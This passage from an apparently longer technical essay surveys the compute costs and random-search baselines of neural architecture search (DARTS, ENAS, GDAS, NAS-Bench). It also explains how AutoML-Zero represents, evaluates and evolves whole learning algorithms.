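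The score predicts accuracy better in some search spaces than in others. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with trained accuracy (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was 0.57 in NAS-Bench-201 but only 0.22 for networks from AmoebaNet's search space. The general pattern of scores stayed the same when Mellor and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, which suggests that the score measures something about the architecture.

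### Which methods kept evolution

The basic versions of these fast methods don't use evolution. ENAS uses reinforcement learning, DARTS and GDAS use gradients, and Mellor and colleagues' method samples candidates at random. However, evolution also works with scores that take little compute, since it only needs a number for each candidate.

The 2022 hardware-aware framework, for example, runs evolution over an already trained shared network. Mellor and colleagues also combined their score with aging evolution, using the ten best-scoring of 20 random networks as the starting population. On NAS-Bench-101 this raised the final accuracy from 93.87% to 93.91%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

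### The reported costs side by side

The CIFAR-10 errors below, except in the last row, are for networks trained with CutOut, so they are lower than some of the earlier figures for the same networks. The AmoebaNet-A error comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained the network with their own code.

| Method | Year | Search type | Reported cost | GPU | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2017 | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 GPU-days | P100 | 2.65% |
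| AmoebaNet-A | 2018 | Evolution | 3,150 GPU-days | K40 | 3.12% |
| ENAS | 2018 | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.45 GPU-days | GTX 1080 Ti | 2.89% |
| DARTS, first-order | 2018 | Gradients, shared weights | 1.5 GPU-days (four runs) | GTX 1080 Ti | 3.00% |
| DARTS, second-order | 2018 | Gradients, shared weights | 4 GPU-days (four runs) | GTX 1080 Ti | 2.76% |
| GDAS, normal cell only | 2019 | Gradients, shared weights | 0.17 GPU-days (one run) | V100 | 2.82% |
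| GDAS, both cells | 2019 | Gradients, shared weights | 0.21 GPU-days (one run) | V100 | 2.93% |
| Training-free score | 2020 | Random sampling | 30 seconds | GTX 1080 Ti | 7.19%* |

\* Average on NAS-Bench-201, whose networks are smaller and have their own training settings. Aging evolution has an error of 6.08% there.

The reported search times are not directly comparable because the GPUs differ and some figures count more runs than others. Dong and Yang say that their search, GDAS, would take about seven hours on a 1080 Ti instead of under four on a V100. They describe it as three times faster than ENAS, but on the same GPU it is only about 1.6 times faster. They also list second-order DARTS at one GPU-day, the figure for a single run, while Liu and colleagues count all four runs.

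Small differences in error don't mean much. When Liu and colleagues trained the NASNet-A cell with their own code, its error was 2.83% instead of the published 2.65%. They also ran the ENAS search eight times, kept the best cell and got 2.91%. On these figures, the searches that used little compute found networks about as good as the searches that used far more, and the remaining differences are no larger than the gap between two laboratories' results for the same cell.

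### What the figures leave out

DARTS used 4 GPU-days for its search, one more to choose between the four cells, and 1.5 to train the final network, for a total of 6.5 GPU-days on CIFAR-10. Training the network for ImageNet took 12 days on one GPU, three times as long as the search. When scoring designs takes little compute, training the final network can easily take more than the search did.

The reported GPU time also excludes the work of tuning the search. Dong and Yang ran GDAS directly on ImageNet with the settings they had used for small datasets. The results were poor, and they concluded that a large dataset might need different settings and careful tuning. Pham and colleagues list several adjustments they found crucial to good performance, including ways to stabilise the skip connections.

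People also had to design the search space, and the faster searches benefited from the slower ones before them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* that NASNet had 13 candidate operations, but later projects often used fewer because researchers had noticed that some were weak and rarely used. The DARTS space has seven, not counting the option of no connection. Searching a smaller set takes less compute, but choosing that set well took knowledge from earlier searches that had used thousands of GPU-days.

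### The dispute over the Evolved Transformer

A mistake about *c* led to a well-known dispute over energy use. In 2019 Google researchers used evolution to improve the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the resulting Evolved Transformer matched the original's quality and was about 1.3 times faster. Also in 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues used this search as an example of how much energy AI research can consume.

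Patterson and colleagues calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that Strubell's estimate of the emissions was 88 times too high. Their own figure, as quoted in *Primer* (2021), is 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 1,360 days of computation on TPUv2 chips, Google's AI processors. This implies that Strubell's estimate was about 280 tonnes.

Most of the gap arose because Strubell and colleagues assumed that the search trained its candidates at full size, when it actually scored them on a much smaller proxy task. This alone made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high, even for an organisation with average equipment. The remaining factor of about 4.7 comes from Google's more efficient hardware and data centres and the lower emissions from its electricity.

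Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, so they had access to details that Strubell's team lacked, but also a reason to prefer a low figure. They add that using the Evolved Transformer instead of the ordinary one cut emissions from training one later model, Meena, by 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search emitted. That calculation counts only the successful search, not others that may have produced nothing useful.

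### Who devised the savings, and where costs stand in 2026

All of these savings came from researchers' ideas, not from an architecture search. Pham and colleagues based weight sharing partly on the 2017 evolution experiments, in which children inherited their parents' weights, and partly on evidence that weights trained for one task can be useful for another. DARTS builds on earlier work that used gradients to tune hyperparameters. GDAS uses a known statistical method for drawing random samples, and the training-free score builds on mathematical work about how networks divide up their inputs. In each case, the researchers understood why the existing method was slow and knew of a technique that could help.

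This matters for the argument with Allen and Greaves because the searches worked without understanding, but people had to understand the searches to cut their cost by a factor of a thousand or more.

By 2020, a search on CIFAR-10 already took so few GPU-hours that reducing them further would have saved little. Xie and colleagues report searches that took 0.1 GPU-days on CIFAR-10 and 2 GPU-days on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 search took a fifteenth of the time Liu and colleagues needed to train their final network.

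Researchers have since continued to develop scores that need little computation. *Graph is all you need?* (2024) introduces a training-free score that runs on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks picked using this score were better on average than those picked using other training-free scores. One of those other scores took about 53 seconds on a GPU to search 100 architectures. *InTrain* (2026) proposes another way to score networks without training them. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents DARTS as a response to the large amount of computation that earlier searches needed.

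The compute needed for a search in 2026 therefore depends mainly on how much training each candidate gets. Training-free scores can rank a hundred small networks in under a minute, and a search with shared weights can take a few hours. Full training still takes far longer, about 700 GPU-days in the 2025 example from Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can avoid it only where they have a quick score they trust for the kind of network they are searching for.

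## How much of the accuracy came from the search

The published accuracy of a network found by architecture search reflects the search itself, the search space that people designed, and the way they trained the final network. To isolate the search's contribution, researchers compare the network with others from the same space that were trained the same way but chosen without a search.

### Random sampling and random search

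*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) defines two baselines with similar names. Random sampling draws one architecture from the space and returns it untested. This takes almost no compute, and the expected accuracy is the average over the whole space. Random search draws many architectures, scores each one and returns the best. It is a search method, but it doesn't use the scores to decide which architectures to try next.

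A search method that beats random sampling picks better designs than the average one, and if it also beats random search on the same budget, it has a useful way of choosing what to try next. If random sampling does nearly as well, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space and the training.

### Eight methods against the average design

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five sets of images. The methods included DARTS, ENAS and the evolutionary NSGA-Net. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times and also drew eight architectures at random from the method's own search space. They trained all sixteen networks in the same way and calculated the relative improvement:

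$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

Here *Acc<sub>m</sub>* is the average accuracy of the searched networks and *Acc<sub>r</sub>* is that of the random ones. If the random networks average 97.00% and the searched ones 97.31%, the relative improvement is 0.32%, which is what DARTS achieved on CIFAR-10.

Of the 40 results, 13 were negative, meaning the search did worse than the average random design. ENAS had the lowest result, −3.44% on CIFAR-100, and a DARTS variant called StacNAS had the highest, +2.87% on the same dataset. The mean of all 40 was about 0.14%. NSGA-Net, the only evolutionary method, did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10 (−0.48%) but had the best average over the five datasets, almost 1%. The order of the methods is uncertain because each result comes from only eight runs.

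The formula makes gains look small when accuracy is already high. In the example above, the error falls from 3.00% to 2.69%, so the searched networks make about a tenth fewer mistakes. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the gains from training.

### What the space and the training contributed

Yang and colleagues also drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them fully on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS network, at 97.24%, was less than one standard deviation above that average. The people who designed the search space had already excluded almost every bad architecture.

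Much of what the search decides is which operations to use, and that choice mattered little. When the researchers replaced the usual operations with a deliberately inefficient set and trained 56 random designs, accuracy shifted by only 0.18 points. They attribute most of the accuracy to the hand-designed structure of the cell.

To measure the effect of training, they took eight random DARTS-space designs and trained them in ten different ways. The most elaborate version used wider networks, 1,500 passes through the data instead of 600, and several techniques that make memorising the pictures harder, such as CutOut. It was more than three percentage points better than the simplest version. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over random sampling from any of the eight searches was 0.69 points. With the full set of techniques, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points short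 of the best published result at the time. (One of the techniques, AutoAugment, itself came from an automated search, so people don't deserve all the credit for the training either.)

These results weaken architecture search as evidence against Allen and Greaves. The search worked without understanding, but it added only a few tenths of a point of accuracy to designs and training methods that people had spent years improving.

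### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

Small differences between designs are also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice, changing only the random seed. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most, which was enough to reorder the designs considerably. The rank correlation between the two sets of results, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.48:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

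Thirty-two designs make 496 pairs. A tau of 0.48 means that about 367 pairs kept their order and 129 reversed it. So a design that beats another in one round of training has about a one in four chance of losing to it in the next. The order of the top two is even less reliable, because they are usually closer in accuracy than two designs picked at random.

A rough calculation shows how much of a winner's lead is likely to be luck. Suppose each score is the sum of the design's real quality and luck, and both follow a bell curve. A tau of 0.48 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

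$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi \times 0.48}{2}\right) \approx 0.68$$

and on average a design keeps about 68% of its lead over the average when someone trains it again. The best of the 214 designs was 0.53 points above the average, so a second training would probably put it about 0.36 points above, at 97.39%. Nearly a third of its lead was luck.

Many searches add another source of error by scoring cells in a small network and then using them in a larger one. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs at two depths, the rank correlation between the two sets of results (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, and some designs moved 18 places in the ranking.

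### Random search with a fair budget

Early papers compared their search methods with very few random architectures. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with only one, and the DARTS paper used the best of 24 on CIFAR-10. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and the same search space.

Li and Talwalkar's first version of random search saves computation by stopping poor candidates early. Each design trains for one pass through the data, the best quarter train for four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. The search scored more than 700 designs in 9 GPU-days. The winning design averaged 3.03% error over ten trainings, compared with 3.29% for the random baseline in the DARTS paper and 2.78% for DARTS when they ran it themselves. They point out that the best of the ten trainings reached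 2.85%, lower than the 2.89% published for ENAS, but comparing the best of ten results with a single published figure favors random search.

The second version adds weight sharing and is roughly ENAS without the controller. The program scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights, and the researchers retrain the best one. That network had an error of 2.85%, which differs from the DARTS result by less than the variation between trainings. The average error over six complete runs was 2.92%. Li and Talwalkar had to tune the method to get these results, because the settings used for DARTS gave much worse networks.

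By these figures, the gradient method in DARTS lowered error by 0.07 to 0.25 percentage points compared with random search. On a second benchmark, which tests next-word prediction, random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS in one run and worse in another, and a hand-designed network did better than both methods.

### What weight sharing does to the rankings

*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared ten runs each of DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, with random sampling. NAO trains a network to predict how accurate an architecture will be and uses the predictions to improve the architecture. On CIFAR-10 the random designs averaged 96.48%, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.76% and NAO 96.86%. The researchers conclude that the methods perform about as well as random sampling, but their statistical tests suggest that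 the small gains for ENAS and NAO were not due to chance. On the word-prediction task, ENAS and DARTS were no different from random sampling, and NAO was worse.

This may be because the space contains nothing much better than the average design, or because the searches fail to find it. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101, where the accuracy of all 423,624 designs is already known. Many better designs existed, but the best that DARTS found in ten runs ranked 57,079th.

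The researchers trace much of the failure to weight sharing. In this space, the ranking from shared weights had an average tau of only 0.195 with the true ranking, which means about 60% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. For a set of 32 small word-prediction networks, tau was practically zero. They then ran ENAS and NAO again, replacing the shared-weight scores with the accuracy each design reaches when trained separately.

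| Method | Scores used in the search | Average accuracy | Rank of best design found | Chance of beating random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | Shared weights | 91.83% | 96,939 | 7% |
| ENAS | Separate training | 93.54% | 4,610 | 90% |
| NAO | Shared weights | 92.59% | 19,552 | 62% |
| NAO | Separate training | 93.08% | 3,543 | 92% |

The last column gives the chance that the best design from ten runs of the method beats the best of ten randomly drawn designs. Both methods could choose good designs once they had reliable scores. Weight sharing had cut the compute needed for search by a factor of more than a thousand, but its scores were often too unreliable for choosing designs.

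*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) similarly reports that the shared-weight ranking matches the true one only loosely, and that the top-ranked design is unlikely to be a good one. The result may depend on how the shared weights are trained, though. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier study by Bender and others that found a strong correlation with a different training scheme, although it checked only a small sample of architectures.

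### Networks with random wiring

In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) connected the nodes of their networks at random. Their most successful method places 32 nodes in a ring, connects each to its four nearest neighbours, then gives each connection a 75% chance of being redirected to a random node. Every node adds up its inputs and applies the same kind of convolution. Each random graph becomes one stage of a network.

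"Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition" reports the average accuracy of five networks wired as ordinary random graphs, not the accuracy of the best one. On ImageNet they averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for a ResNet that needs about the same computation. A smaller version averaged 74.7%, roughly matching networks of that size found by searches that took thousands of GPU-days. NASNet-A reached 74.0%, and three versions of AmoebaNet reached 74.0%, 74.5% and 75.7%.

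The comparison with ResNet somewhat favours the random networks, which had about a quarter more weights and were trained with an extra technique. Their accuracy also depended on human choices, because the researchers had tried several recipes and settings before choosing this one. Networks from the same recipe usually differed by only a few tenths of a point, but one of the other recipes gave networks about three points worse. The researchers argue that such work doesn't automate machine learning, because people now design the process that generates networks instead of the networks themselves.

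### Fair comparisons on tabulated benchmarks

Some of these problems come from comparing methods badly, and a benchmark with precomputed scores solves several of them. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design in their search space three times at each of four training lengths. This produced more than five million trained networks and took over 100 years of TPU time. Other researchers can now run a search by looking up each design's score instead of training it, so every method is tested on the same search space with the same training, and hundreds of repeats take very little time.

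Most designs in the table are more than 90% accurate. The best averages 94.32%, and a cell modelled on ResNet reaches 93.12%, so even a perfect search could improve on this human design by only 1.2 points. But only about one random draw in 50,000 yields one of the best dozen designs, so 1,000 draws have only about a 2% chance of including one.

Evolution has an advantage here because similar designs tend to have similar accuracy. Ying and colleagues calculate that about 35% of the space lies within six small changes of a top design. A search that keeps good designs and alters them slightly can use this, whereas random search can't. *Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compares random search and aging evolution with a method that predicts accuracy from the designs already tested. To find the best design in the table, random search needed 22 times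 as many samples as that method and aging evolution needed 8 times as many, so evolution needed a little over a third as many as random search.

This fits the earlier result in the NASNet space, where evolution also beat random search. *pTNAS* (2024) reports a similar result in networks for tabular data. Among four search strategies, evolution consistently needed few samples to find good designs.

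Researchers can build a complete table of results only for a small space. For larger ones, they train a sample of the designs and fit a model that predicts the rest. Lindauer and Hutter describe NAS-Bench-301, which covers the whole DARTS space using about 60,000 trained networks. In a check on NAS-Bench-101, *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) finds that such a model ranks aging evolution and random search in the same order as the real table, though it slightly overestimates their final performance.

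### Wider search spaces

Yang and colleagues recommend search spaces that contain bad designs as well as good ones, since a narrow space limits the search to what experts already know. Random search is less competitive in such spaces. *Evolutionary-Neural Hybrid Agents for Architecture Search* (2018) tests the same methods on NAS-Bench-101 and on the task "Learn to count". Random search did much better on NAS-Bench-101, where a large share of the designs are nearly as good as the best, than on "Learn to count".

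The einspace search space is much wider and uses grammar-like rules to build architectures from small parts. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists results for aging evolution in this space on ten varied tasks, starting from the hand-designed Wide ResNet. The evolved networks beat Wide ResNet on seven tasks and did worse than it on the other three. On one image task, the error fell from 85.77% to 66.37%, a far larger gain than any in the DARTS space.

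People still contribute to the result when the search space is this free. The einspace paper found that starting from a human design helps, so human knowledge enters through the first network instead of the limits on the space. AutoML-Zero gave up more of that help by searching among programs made of basic mathematical operations, where almost every random candidate is useless.

### Search against random baselines in 2025 and 2026

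Recent results still depend on the search space. *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) compares four versions of tree search, which builds a network one decision at a time, with random search and a hand-designed network. Random search did very badly, with a test loss of 0.88. The hand-designed network had a loss of 0.57, and only one of the four tree searches beat it, with 0.54. The network found by that search had 48,209 weights, compared with 120,441 in the hand-designed one, so the main benefit was its smaller size.

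*Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tests both baselines on networks whose units communicate through the timing of pulses. Random sampling did worst, picking the best of 100 random designs did better, and the proposed search did best. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as a strong baseline that often matches or beats more structured methods. But it relies mainly on older work showing that random search beats trying every point on a grid when tuning hyperparameters, which is weak evidence about evolutionary search.

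Jeong and colleagues measure how much a search improves a design that is already good. In their system, a language model designs a network and then builds a search space around it by suggesting alternatives for its parts. A conventional search, by default aging evolution, tests up to 160 combinations. On seven classification tasks, the search reduced the average error from 14.07% for the language model's own designs to 13.06%. This comparison doesn't include random search on the same budget, so it suggests that testing more combinations helped, but not that evolution chose them better than chance would have.

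## AutoML-Zero: how whole learning algorithms are represented, tested and changed

In the architecture searches, people supplied finished parts such as convolutions, and gradient descent trained every candidate. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed both. It searches for the whole learning algorithm, including the rule that adjusts the weights, and its candidates are short programs made of basic mathematical operations. *RecRSI* (2026) places AutoML-Zero at the start of a line of work that leads to FunSearch, in which a language model writes the candidate programs.

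### Three functions and a small memory

Each candidate has three functions, each a list of instructions run in order. Setup runs once, at the start, and can set the initial weights and the learning rate. Predict makes a prediction for one example. Learn runs after each prediction during training and can change the weights.

The functions share a memory with separate addresses for scalars (single numbers, at s0, s1 and so on), vectors (lists of numbers, at v0, v1, ...) and matrices (square grids of numbers, at m0, m1, ...). If each example has 16 features, or input numbers, every vector has 16 entries and every matrix is 16 by 16. The main experiment allows 8 scalars, 14 vectors and 3 matrices, with at most 21 instructions in Setup, 21 in Predict and 45 in Learn.

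An instruction names an operation, the addresses it reads and the address where it writes the result. The earlier one-weight example of gradient descent takes seven instructions:

```
Setup:    v1[0] = 0.5         # starting weight
          s2 = 0.1            # learning rate
Predict:  s1 = dot(v1, v0)    # weight times input
Learn:    s3 = s0 - s1        # target minus prediction
          s3 = s2 * s3        # scale by the learning rate
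          v2 = s3 * v0        # multiply by the input
          v1 = v1 + v2        # adjust the weight
```

With an input of 2 and a target of 3, running Predict and then Learn raises the weight to 0.9, as before. The same instructions work with more features, because "dot" multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the products.

### The 65 operations

Real and colleagues chose the operations by imagining a school mathematics course that stops just before calculus. The list has 65 operations, including one that does nothing. The others cover arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, maximum and minimum, vector and matrix algebra, averages and standard deviations, and writing constants or random numbers into memory.

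They left out derivatives, matrix decompositions and anything specific to machine learning. No instruction calculates the slope of the loss, so a program that uses gradient descent has to compute it from ordinary arithmetic, as the Learn function above does. The remaining operations are only loosely "high-school level", since they include the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another, and a step function that turns positive numbers into 1 and all others into 0.

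In the main experiment, Setup can only write constants and random numbers, while Predict and Learn can use 58 of the operations. An instruction to add two scalars has three addresses, each with eight options, so it has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 versions. Adding two vectors has 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744. All 58 operations together give about 26,000 different instructions, not including the choice of constants. Ten lines of code therefore have about 10<sup>44</sup> possible versions, compared with about 3×10<sup>29</sup> encodings in the whole space that produced AmoebaNet-A. Many of these ten-line programs do the same thing, but far more do nothing useful.

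### The evaluation loop

A fixed procedure, written by the researchers, runs every candidate:

```
set all memory to zero
run Setup
for each training example:
    v0 = features
    run Predict
    s1 = Normalize(s1)
    s0 = correct label
    run Learn
for each validation example:
    v0 = features
    run Predict
    s1 = Normalize(s1)
    add Loss(correct label, s1) to the total
return the average validation loss
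```

The value in s1 after Predict runs is the prediction. In two-class tasks, Normalize turns it into a probability.

The program cannot read the answer before it predicts, because when Predict runs, v0 holds the features of the current example but s0 still holds the label of the previous one. During validation, the correct labels never enter the memory and Learn doesn't run. What the program learned in training is still in memory, because the procedure clears the memory only at the start.

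The search usually tests each candidate on several tasks and uses the median accuracy as its fitness. With a single task, a program can score well without learning anything if the right weights are written into its code. In one experiment with artificial data, evolution produced such a program. When Real and colleagues used 100 tasks, each with different correct weights, fixed weights no longer worked and the search had to find a learning rule.

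The search can't change the loop, which presents one example at a time and always runs Predict before Learn. The programs can't contain loops of their own, so a network with several layers needs separate instructions for each layer.

### Mutations from an empty program

The search uses aging evolution, which discards the oldest candidate at each step. In the main experiment, each population has 100 programs, all empty at first. An empty program leaves s1 at zero, which Normalize turns into a probability of 0.5 for every picture, so the program does no better than guessing.

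Each cycle draws 10 programs at random and copies the most accurate. In 90% of cases, the search then changes the copy with one of three mutations, each equally likely:

- insert a random instruction at a random place in one function, or remove one;
- replace all the instructions in one function with random ones;
- change one argument of one instruction, such as the address it reads or a constant.

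The search is twice as likely to remove an instruction as to insert one, which keeps programs from growing unnecessarily. To change a constant, the search multiplies it by a random number between 0.5 and 2, and in 10% of cases also flips its sign.

Most mutations to a working program make it worse or have no effect. If the search removes the last line of the seven-line program above, the weight never changes again. If it inserts an instruction that writes to an address no other instruction reads, the predictions don't change.

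### Making each test fast

The AmoebaNet-A search spent hours on each candidate, which is too slow for a search that needs trillions of them. Real and colleagues report speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, or 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per program.

**Small tasks.** Each proxy task is to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, such as birds and trucks, with 8,000 pictures for training and 2,000 for validation. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which the researchers reduce to between 8 and 256 by multiplying them by a random matrix. Multiplying a square matrix by a vector takes about 9.4 million multiplications with 3,072 features, but 256 with 16 features. There are 45 possible pairs of classes, and 100 random matrices for each pair give 4,500 tasks. The search uses the tasks from 36 pairs, and the researchers keep those from the other nine for choosing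 among the finished programs.

**Detecting equivalent programs.** Before testing a program in full, the search trains it for 10 steps and validates it on 10 examples, always the same ones. It truncates the 20 predictions and combines them into one number, the program's fingerprint. If this matches one of the 100,000 fingerprints stored from earlier programs, the search reuses the earlier score. The fingerprint depends on what a program does rather than on its code, so two programs with no line in common can match.

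Repeats are very common. Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, tested the technique on several kinds of search, and in every experiment more than half of the candidates had come up before. If a share *h* of the candidates are repeats and fingerprints cost almost nothing, then

$$\text{speed-up} \approx \frac{1}{1-h}$$

Real and colleagues report a fourfold speed-up, which by this formula means that about three-quarters of their candidates were repeats.

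The search skips the test for a repeated program but still adds the program to the population. Two programs that make the same predictions now may behave differently after another mutation.

**Early rejection.** The search also stops testing weak candidates before they finish training. It sets a minimum accuracy, called a hurdle, at the 75th percentile of the distinct scores in the current population, so the hurdle rises as the population improves. The paper's main text reports a fivefold speedup from this, but its supplement reports a 75% saving in computation, which would be a fourfold speedup. The search also stops any program that produces infinite or undefined numbers, makes a very large error, or takes more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

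Each processor core is a separate worker with its own population of programs. After every 100 to 10,000 tests, a worker sends 50 of its programs to a central server and gets back 50 drawn at random from all the workers, so a useful discovery on one core can spread to the rest. The researchers also gave half of the workers a different dataset, the handwritten digits of MNIST, to make the programs more varied.

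### What each upgrade added

Real and colleagues tested four of these upgrades by adding them one at a time. They ran each version of the search 30 times, on 1,000 cores for five days. A run succeeded if its best program exceeded 75.0% accuracy on new tasks, which was the accuracy of a plain neural network trained by gradient descent.

| Search method | Average accuracy of best program | Share of runs that succeeded |
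|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 70.3% | 0.00 |
| + exchange between workers | 70.7% | 0.00 |
| + detection of equivalent programs | 72.4% | 0.13 |
| + handwritten digits for half the workers | 72.9% | 0.27 |
| + early rejection | 73.8% | 0.53 |

A share of 0.53 is 16 runs out of 30, with a margin of error of about ±0.18. Even with every upgrade, the best programs were on average less accurate than the neural network, so the runs that failed must have been much less accurate than it.

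This search was easier than the main experiment because Real and colleagues allowed only the operations needed to build a neural network trained by gradient descent. Computing power mattered as much as the upgrades. With all four upgrades, the share of successful runs fell to 0.10 on 100 cores and to zero on 10 cores.

Gillard and colleagues, including all four AutoML-Zero researchers, later wrote that the 2020 experiments did not control for overfitting and so could not show that detecting equivalent programs had caused the better final results. The 2020 table does report accuracy on new tasks, but the later study tested the technique more carefully. Gillard's team ran AutoML-Zero with and without it on the same computing budget and checked the winning programs on new data. The technique made the search faster, and the final programs were at least as good as those found without it.

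### How rare the working programs are

To measure how difficult the search is, Real and colleagues generated random programs and counted how many were acceptable, meaning that they made smaller errors than a hand-designed reference algorithm. They used artificial linear and affine regression tasks with eight features. In linear regression, the correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, and affine regression adds a constant to that sum.

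They made these tasks much easier than the main experiment by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function to match a known solution. Without these restrictions, random search would have found nothing. In two of the four tests, the search had to find only the Learn function.

| What the search had to find | Random programs per acceptable one | Evolution's success rate compared with random search |
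|---|---|---|
| Learn function for linear regression | 10<sup>6</sup> | 2.9 times |
| Whole program for linear regression | 10<sup>7</sup> | 5.6 times |
| Learn function for affine regression | 10<sup>9</sup> | 150 times |
| Whole program for affine regression | 10<sup>12</sup> | 23,000 times |

Adding one constant to the formula made acceptable programs about 100,000 times rarer. In the DARTS search space, by contrast, the average random design was almost as accurate as the published winner.

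Evolution finds an acceptable affine program only about once in 43 million tries, even though its success rate is 23,000 times that of random search. Each evolution run in this comparison tested 10,000 programs, so only about one run in 4,300 succeeded. Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run, even if a run produced several acceptable programs, so the table probably understates evolution's advantage.

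Real and Liang (2020) write in a blog post, also titled *AutoML-Zero*, that an accurate algorithm might be as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup> candidates. That number is for affine regression with the restrictions above. Nobody has measured how rare good programs are in the main experiment, where the tasks are harder and the space is far larger.

### Why evolution's advantage grows

Random search has to get every line of a program right in the same draw. Suppose a program needs five particular lines, and a random draw gets each of them right one time in 100. All five will be right, on average, once in 100<sup>5</sup> draws, or ten billion. If each correct line raises the score by itself, a search that keeps its improvements needs about 100 tries per line, or 500 in total. A sixth line would multiply the number of random draws by 100 but add only about 100 tries to the search that keeps its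 improvements.

This is the best case for evolution. If the score didn't change until all the lines were in place, evolution would have nothing to select and would lose its advantage. Real learning algorithms fall between these two cases, since only some of their parts are useful alone.

For a task with two classes, labelled 1 and 0, one possible path to gradient descent goes like this:

1. Setup fills v1 with random weights, and Predict calculates `s1 = dot(v1, v0)`. Some random weights will do slightly better than guessing.
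2. Learn gains the lines `v2 = s0 * v0` and `v1 = v1 + v2`. These add up the features of all the training pictures labelled 1, so new pictures that resemble them get higher scores. This is a crude form of learning.
3. A mutation inserts `s3 = s0 - s1` at the top of Learn. No other line reads s3, so the predictions stay the same.
4. Another mutation changes s0 to s3 in the line that calculates v2. The program now adjusts its weights in proportion to its error, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

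Steps 1, 2 and 4 can each raise the score. Step 4 depends on step 3, which can't raise the score itself, so it helps to keep equivalent programs in the population.

The actual runs followed a broadly similar order. Real and Liang report that linear models with fixed weights appeared first, then a flawed version of gradient descent, which later mutations soon corrected. Real and colleagues call such intermediate discoveries stepping stones and attribute evolution's advantage over random search to them.

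### How many programs the main experiment tested

The main experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores. The usual running time was five days, or 432,000 seconds, and the stated speed was 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. The lower speed gives

$$10{,}000 \times 432{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \approx 10^{13}$$

programs, and the higher speed gives about 4×10<sup>13</sup>. These totals are estimates from the stated rates, not counts that the researchers published.

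The researchers' own figure is lower. In their entry for the Humies, a competition for evolutionary computation that matches human achievements, Real and colleagues write that a single experiment "evaluated a trillion algorithms", or 10<sup>12</sup>. The figure may be rounded or may exclude repeats. If three-quarters of the candidates were repeats, the lower estimate would fall to about 2×10<sup>12</sup> programs that the search had to test. Some tasks in the main experiment also had 256 features, which would have slowed the search.

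One such experiment uses 50,000 core-days, or about 137 years on one core. These are CPU cores, so the figure is not comparable with the GPU-days of architecture search. Real and colleagues report results from 20 experiments, which used about a million core-days in total if all of them were this large.

At a rate of one acceptable program in 10<sup>12</sup>, a random search of 10<sup>13</sup> to 4×10<sup>13</sup> programs would find 10 to 40 that could do affine regression. That rate applies only under restrictions that made those programs easier to find. In the main experiment, evolution had no such restrictions and had to find programs that could learn to classify pictures.

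## What AutoML-Zero discovered and what it was given

AutoML-Zero is known for two results. Evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, and in another experiment it turned empty programs into an image classifier more accurate than such a network. The researchers gave the search far more help in the first experiment, but accounts of the project often merge the two. Real and colleagues write in their blog post that the method rediscovered two-layer networks with backpropagation on small image classification problems, and they add in their competition entry that the search starts from empty code. But the only such network documented in the paper evolved from random programs, on artificial data that contained no images.

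In a third experiment, the researchers used the rediscovered network as a starting point and changed the task. Real and colleagues give these settings for the three:

| | Rediscovered network | Image classifier | Adaptations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Random numbers labelled by a two-layer network | Pairs of picture classes | Pictures, with altered training conditions |
| Starting programs | Random | Empty | The rediscovered network |
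| Operations allowed in Predict | 3 | 58 | 58 |
| Operations allowed in Learn | 8 | 58 | 58 |
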